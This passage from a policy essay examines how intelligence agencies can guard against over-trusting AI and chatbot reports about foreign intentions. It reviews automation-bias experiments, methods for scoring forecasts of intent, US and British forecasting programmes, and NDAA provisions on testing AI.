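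There is conflicting evidence about how well governments can already influence chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda 33% of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. They thought the chatbots mostly cited Pravda sites on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The two tests used different questions, which probably explains much of the gap. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, warning work is still vulnerable, because the first signs of a crisis often appear in places few reporters cover.

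Fakes may also lead people to stop believing true information. In August 2026, about a month before CNN's story, Frank Bradley, who commands US special operations forces, warned that AI fakes were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). Leaders who distrust digital information might dismiss a genuine warning.

### Experiments on trust in machines

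Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran one of the classic experiments on automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, published in 1999, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that pointed out problems and some without. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3% of the same problems. When the computer gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it roughly two-thirds of the time.

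In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their answers after receiving a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to reject the AI system's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' trust also varied with how hard the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

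The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make staff more likely to over-rely on it, which is a concern for a department that is giving chatbots to three million people. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for mistakes. Identifying an aircraft also has a clear right answer, which judging a government's intentions may not. The study does not show how often a trained analyst would pass on a false cargo report.

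A 2023 study of professionals, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, comes closer to the analyst's job. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 management consultants. In one task, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, the consultants combined a spreadsheet with interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. Consultants working alone were correct 84% of the time, while those using GPT-4 were correct between 60% and 70% of the time. On another set of tasks, which suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and did better work.

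Newer models would probably solve the brand problem, so they should now mislead professionals on fewer tasks. But better models may make people check less. Dell'Acqua found this in a separate experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 recruiters assessed job applications. Those given a more accurate AI put in less effort and did worse than those who knew theirs was weaker.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including Tetlock, found a more encouraging result in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult. Some had a chatbot instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than a comparison group with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. Surprisingly, the overconfident chatbot helped almost as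 much as the other one, perhaps because discussing a question with anyone makes people think harder. However, six questions are few, and one of them had an outsized effect on the results.

The participants in all these experiments knew that their advice came from a machine, as did the analyst who questioned the chatbot about the Chinese ship. The officers who prepared to board were in a different position, because the command seems to have learned only at the last moment that AI had produced the report. Automation bias may explain why the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, but the officers trusted what looked like ordinary intelligence. A label would have told them where the report came from, but Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that officers who knew only a little about AI might then have trusted it more.

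## How predictions of intent can be checked against outcomes

How much officers should trust a machine's report depends on how often such reports have proved right. Inspectors can check a claim about a ship's cargo by opening the containers, but a claim about a government's intentions is harder to check because outsiders usually see only what the government eventually does.

### What an outcome shows about intent

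In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump approved retaliatory air strikes and then cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes before they were due. If an analyst in Tehran had given a 90% chance of a strike that night, believing Trump had decided on one, the analyst would have been right about his intent but had a squared error of 0.81. A second analyst who gave 10%, believing Trump was bluffing, would have misread him but had a better score of 0.01.

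If an analyst reports in November that a leader has decided to invade, but the leader doesn't decide until February, the invasion will seem to confirm a report that was false when it was written. Analysts should therefore state whether they think the leader has already decided or is only likely to decide by a given date.

Bick and Potter (2026) argue in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* that leaders also lie more about timing than about aims. Putin assured President Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and days before the 2022 invasion he told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull troops back. But he had been open for years about wanting to stop Ukraine moving towards the West. A forecaster who understood that aim could still score badly on questions with a deadline.

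### Warnings that prevent the attack they predict

A government that receives a warning may reinforce a border or threaten sanctions, and the other side may then give up its plan. Ikani quotes a 1994 observation that, for this reason, "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms".

Warnings that prevent attacks can make a good forecaster look overconfident. Suppose a warning office gives an 80% chance of attack on 20 occasions, and 16 of the 20 governments do intend to attack, so the office is perfectly calibrated about intent. If the warnings lead to countermeasures that stop four of the attacks, 12 take place. An auditor who counts attacks will find that events the office rated at 80% happened 60% of the time.

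One way to detect whether countermeasures prevented a predicted action is to compare warnings that leaders acted on with warnings they ignored. If 80% of the ignored warnings came true but only 60% of those acted on did, countermeasures probably caused the difference. The comparison is imperfect because leaders tend to act on the warnings they find most convincing, so the two groups differ from the start.

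Without such evidence, the argument can be used to excuse any false alarm. The KGB could have used it to claim that its vigilance had deterred NATO from a nuclear attack.

### How little one success proves

If a system gives an event an 80% chance and the event happens, that is weak evidence that the system's probabilities are accurate. Suppose such events really happen either 80% of the time, as predicted, or only 60% of the time, which would make the system overconfident. The event was 1.33 times as likely in the first case as in the second (0.8/0.6), so someone who thought the two cases equally likely should raise their probability for the first from 50% to 57%. A miss would be stronger evidence in the other direction, because it is half as likely in the first case as in the second (0.2/0.4).

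An auditor can work out how many forecasts it would take to expose the error reliably:

n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 36

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of wrongly doubting a sound system, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the overconfident one. The formula is approximate, but the table gives exact chances for an auditor who raises doubts whenever there are suspiciously few hits.

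| Forecasts at 80% | Auditor doubts the system if hits are at most | Chance of doubting a sound system | Chance of catching one whose true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 37% |
| 20 | 12 | 3% | 58% |
| 36 | 24 | 4% | 84% |

Smaller errors take far longer to find. If the true rate were 70%, the same formula gives about 137 forecasts.

The forecasts also have to be independent. Thirty-six daily forecasts about one crisis mostly repeat each other and count as little more than one. At the rate of Grabo's dozen warning problems in twenty years, it would take sixty years to collect 36 independent ones.

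A large set of forecasts may cover only a small number of questions. RAND's public forecasting platform recorded 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, but on only 298 scored questions. Spread evenly over ten levels of probability, that is about 30 questions per level, slightly too few to tell an event rate of 80% from one of 60%.

### Forecasts that outsiders can check

Forecasters can keep a forecast secret and later prove that they made it before the event. They first publish the forecast's hash, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single letter of the file changes the hash, so when the forecasters release the file, anyone can confirm that it is the original. They should add some random characters to the file, or a rival could discover the forecast by hashing likely sentences until one matched. A hash dated October 2021 would show whether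 Rhombus Power made the forecast it claims on Ukraine.

A company can seal many forecasts and later open only the ones that came true. If it seals ten independent forecasts, each with a 10% chance of coming true, it has a 65% chance of having at least one success to advertise. To prevent this selective reporting, forecasters have to register every forecast with an outside body, as the EMBERS team did when it emailed all its alerts to IARPA for MITRE to score.

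Because wars are rare, it also helps to ask about steps toward one, such as whether an army will move field hospitals to a border by a certain date. One crisis can supply many such questions, though their answers are related. But an analyst may forecast every troop movement correctly and still misjudge the leader's intent, as French intelligence did in 2022. The most useful questions are those whose answers would differ between an attack and a bluff, such as whether blood supplies will follow the troops to the border.

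Conditional forecasts deal more directly with the problem that a warning can change events. An analyst gives one probability of attack if the government does nothing and another if it reinforces the border. Only one condition comes true, so nobody can score the other forecast. IARPA funded research on this kind of "what if" forecasting in its FOCUS programme from 2017 to 2021, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022).

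The conditions attached to a forecast are also hard to word. Bick and Potter write that in 2003 Putin reportedly told Viktor Yanukovych, then Ukraine's prime minister, that Russia would occupy Crimea, the Donbas and much of south-eastern Ukraine if Ukraine signed an association agreement with the European Union. This accurately described what Putin was willing to do. But Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March 2014, three days before Ukraine signed the first part of the agreement. A scorer who applied the condition strictly would have had to discard the forecast.

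Any score should be compared with that of a simple rule applied to the same questions. For intent, one such rule is to take leaders at their word. Bick and Potter's argument implies that this would work well for long-term aims. For example, Russia's 2015 intervention in Syria surprised American officials even though Moscow had repeatedly signalled how much Assad's government mattered to it. Bick and Potter accept that leaders bluff, but because the leader did act in their main cases, those cases don't show how many threats came to nothing. A fair test would list every threat that a set of leaders, including North Korea's, made over several years and count how many they carried out. A chatbot that imitates a leader would be worth using only if it predicted better than this rule.

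### Captured records and auditors with clearance

The most direct way to check an assessment of intent is to read the other government's files. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, researchers for the US military's Joint Forces Command studied captured documents and interviewed captured officials. Their study, the *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), found that Saddam Hussein had expected France and Russia to restrain the United States, and had feared a revolt at home more than an American march on Baghdad. Forecasters who assumed that he saw the danger as Washington did would have misjudged his actions.

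Even complete access may not settle a question about intent. The CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons that American agencies had described in an October 2002 estimate. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, but that Saddam wanted to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The investigators had Iraq's files and had Saddam in custody, but they found no written plan for a revival and inferred his intent largely from what his aides had understood him to want.

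Predictions of intent can be checked against a government's internal files, but these usually become available because the government has lost a war or collapsed. The method therefore covers Saddam's Iraq and East Germany much better than China or today's Russia. It also takes years. To use it well, an agency would have to write down precise claims in advance, such as "the leader has ordered preparations to attack", and later ask historians who had not seen the forecasts whether the claims were true. Published archives make poor tests of language models, because the models' training data may include them.

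Auditors with security clearance can check forecasts sooner because they can read files that are still secret. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the assessments of Soviet fears in 1983 and found that the agencies had been far too confident. The review shows the value of giving outsiders this access, but it covered a single case that people already suspected had gone wrong, so it could not show how often the agencies were right. To measure that, auditors would need either every forecast or a random sample that the agency did not pick, along with permission to publish the results.

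### What American and British agencies have tried

In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with adding percentages to judgements in two of its main series of reports, according to an article from the CIA. In 2004, after the 9/11 attacks and the mistaken estimate on Iraq, Congress required reviews of how well intelligence reports express uncertainty, according to the National Intelligence University. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current rules from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies (ODNI), gives analysts a choice of two sets of terms for expressing likelihood.

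| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges are better than undefined words, but both 60% and 80% fall within "likely". An auditor who found that 60% of "likely" events had happened could not fault the agency, even if its analysts had all privately meant 80%.

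It is also uncertain how closely people follow the scale. In The Cipher Brief, an analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments reported that only a tiny percentage used it, because plain words work better with readers, though this is one person's experience. Most officials Ciocca and colleagues interviewed wanted percentages, and when asked what "moderately likely" meant, most gave answers between 50% and 75%.

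The standards also require each agency to review its own reports. Reviewers check, for example, whether a report describes its sources, considers other explanations and lists the signs that would change its conclusion. Agencies could turn those signs into the dated questions described above. Accuracy is also one of the criteria, but the standards don't require agencies to count how often the events they called "likely" happened. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman report in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the intelligence agencies resist such counts and prefer critical review. Review has an advantage, because reviewers can recognize a sound assessment even when an unlikely outcome follows. But detecting overconfidence in well-argued reports requires comparing many of them with events.

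The agencies' classified prediction market did produce scores, and fear of them may have helped end it in 2020. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed speculated that middle managers disliked the market because it "would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". An analyst admitted to having thought the market's users were bored people "who did not have an actual job". Sixty per cent of those interviewed favoured requiring analysts to cite crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement, although others thought this would become box-ticking.

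Britain's forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, opened in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies estimating, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. Users give probabilities directly instead of trading, and the site ranks them by accuracy. They made more than 10,000 forecasts in the first year. Ciocca and colleagues recommend it to the United States as a model, mainly because so many people from so many departments took part. There seem to be no public figures for its accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether it forecast well. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *INFER x Cosmic Bazaar Collaboration* lists what seems to be its latest public activity, a set of joint questions with an American platform on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, closing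 in January 2024.

That American platform, INFER, began in 2022 as the public part of a plan by the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates. The plan also included two platforms for government staff. RAND later took over the public one and has since closed it, leaving a read-only archive of the 298 questions. In an article he co-wrote for *Lawfare*, Horowitz counted a dozen American forecasting programmes that began between 2008 and 2018, nearly all of which ended. One reportedly held the agencies' largest ever collection of data on the accuracy of analysts' judgements. When a programme like that stops, the agencies lose the long run of scores they need to check whether events they rate 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

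RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose combining forecasting with methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning. Analysts may resist this less than a separate prediction market, but it would improve accuracy only if someone also scored the forecasts against outcomes.

### Rules for testing AI

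Section 6602 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law in December 2025, requires the head of each intelligence agency to track and evaluate the performance of AI that the agency buys or builds, including its "efficacy" and trustworthiness. The text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025), does not set a method, a schedule or a standard to compare the results with. An agency could meet the requirement by testing how well a chatbot summarises documents, without ever checking AI predictions about foreign leaders.

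Section 6603 requires testing standards for publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Those standards could include forecasting tests, but the public cannot yet tell whether they do. The two sections may also miss cases like the false report about the Chinese ship, because they apply to the intelligence community, and the legal definition of that term does not list Special Operations Command, where the analyst worked.

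The same act requires annual surveys of whether intelligence staff see bias or political pressure in their agencies' analysis. These surveys may reveal a serious problem, but not an error that nobody has noticed.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recommended formal accreditation for AI systems in intelligence work. Systems would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of known biases. Each organisation would then test a system for its own purposes.

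The senior officials in that study trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes, and this caution seems right for intent as well. Developers can measure how often a program misses a tank in a satellite photograph because people can label thousands of photographs. Nobody has thousands of cases in which the leader's real intention is known, so an accredited system could have a well-measured error rate for tanks but none for intentions.

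### A correct forecast and a warning that leaders heed

A forecast score measures only whether the prediction was right. Ikani's typology also covers what happens to the warning afterwards. It grades three dimensions on a five-grade scale from full success to complete failure: analysis (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the right people) and politics (whether leaders took it seriously). Ikani graded three cases, using 23 public records and other published accounts.

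| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate |
| EU warnings before Russia took Crimea | Moderate | Near success | Significant failure |

American intelligence agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent phoned the committee, and a switchboard operator passed him to a general help desk. An employee who spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails. Scoring only the analysts' judgement would count this case as a success, although the warning did not prevent the leak.

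The warnings about Crimea were communicated better but were not believed. In October 2013 EU diplomats in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed the association agreement, and the EU's consulate there reported troop movements in early 2014. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers pressed the point with their colleagues, who dismissed them as hawks.

Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine in 2022 as a success even though Russia invaded, because leaders received it in time, believed it and considered what to do. This standard avoids blaming analysts for other people's decisions, but it is lenient, since a warning could count as a success even if leaders discussed it carefully and then did very little.

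The grades rest on one scholar's reading of events whose outcomes were known. Readers could disagree about the boundaries between grades, such as "minor" and "noticeable" delays, and Ikani does not report a check by a second reader. An agency could make the grading more objective by recording when each warning arrived, who read it and which options were still open. It could then score the forecast itself with probabilities.

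Keeping the three grades separate matters most for false warnings. The report about the Chinese ship circulated quickly, and commanders believed it and sent aircraft. It did very well on process and politics until officials looked at the analysis again.
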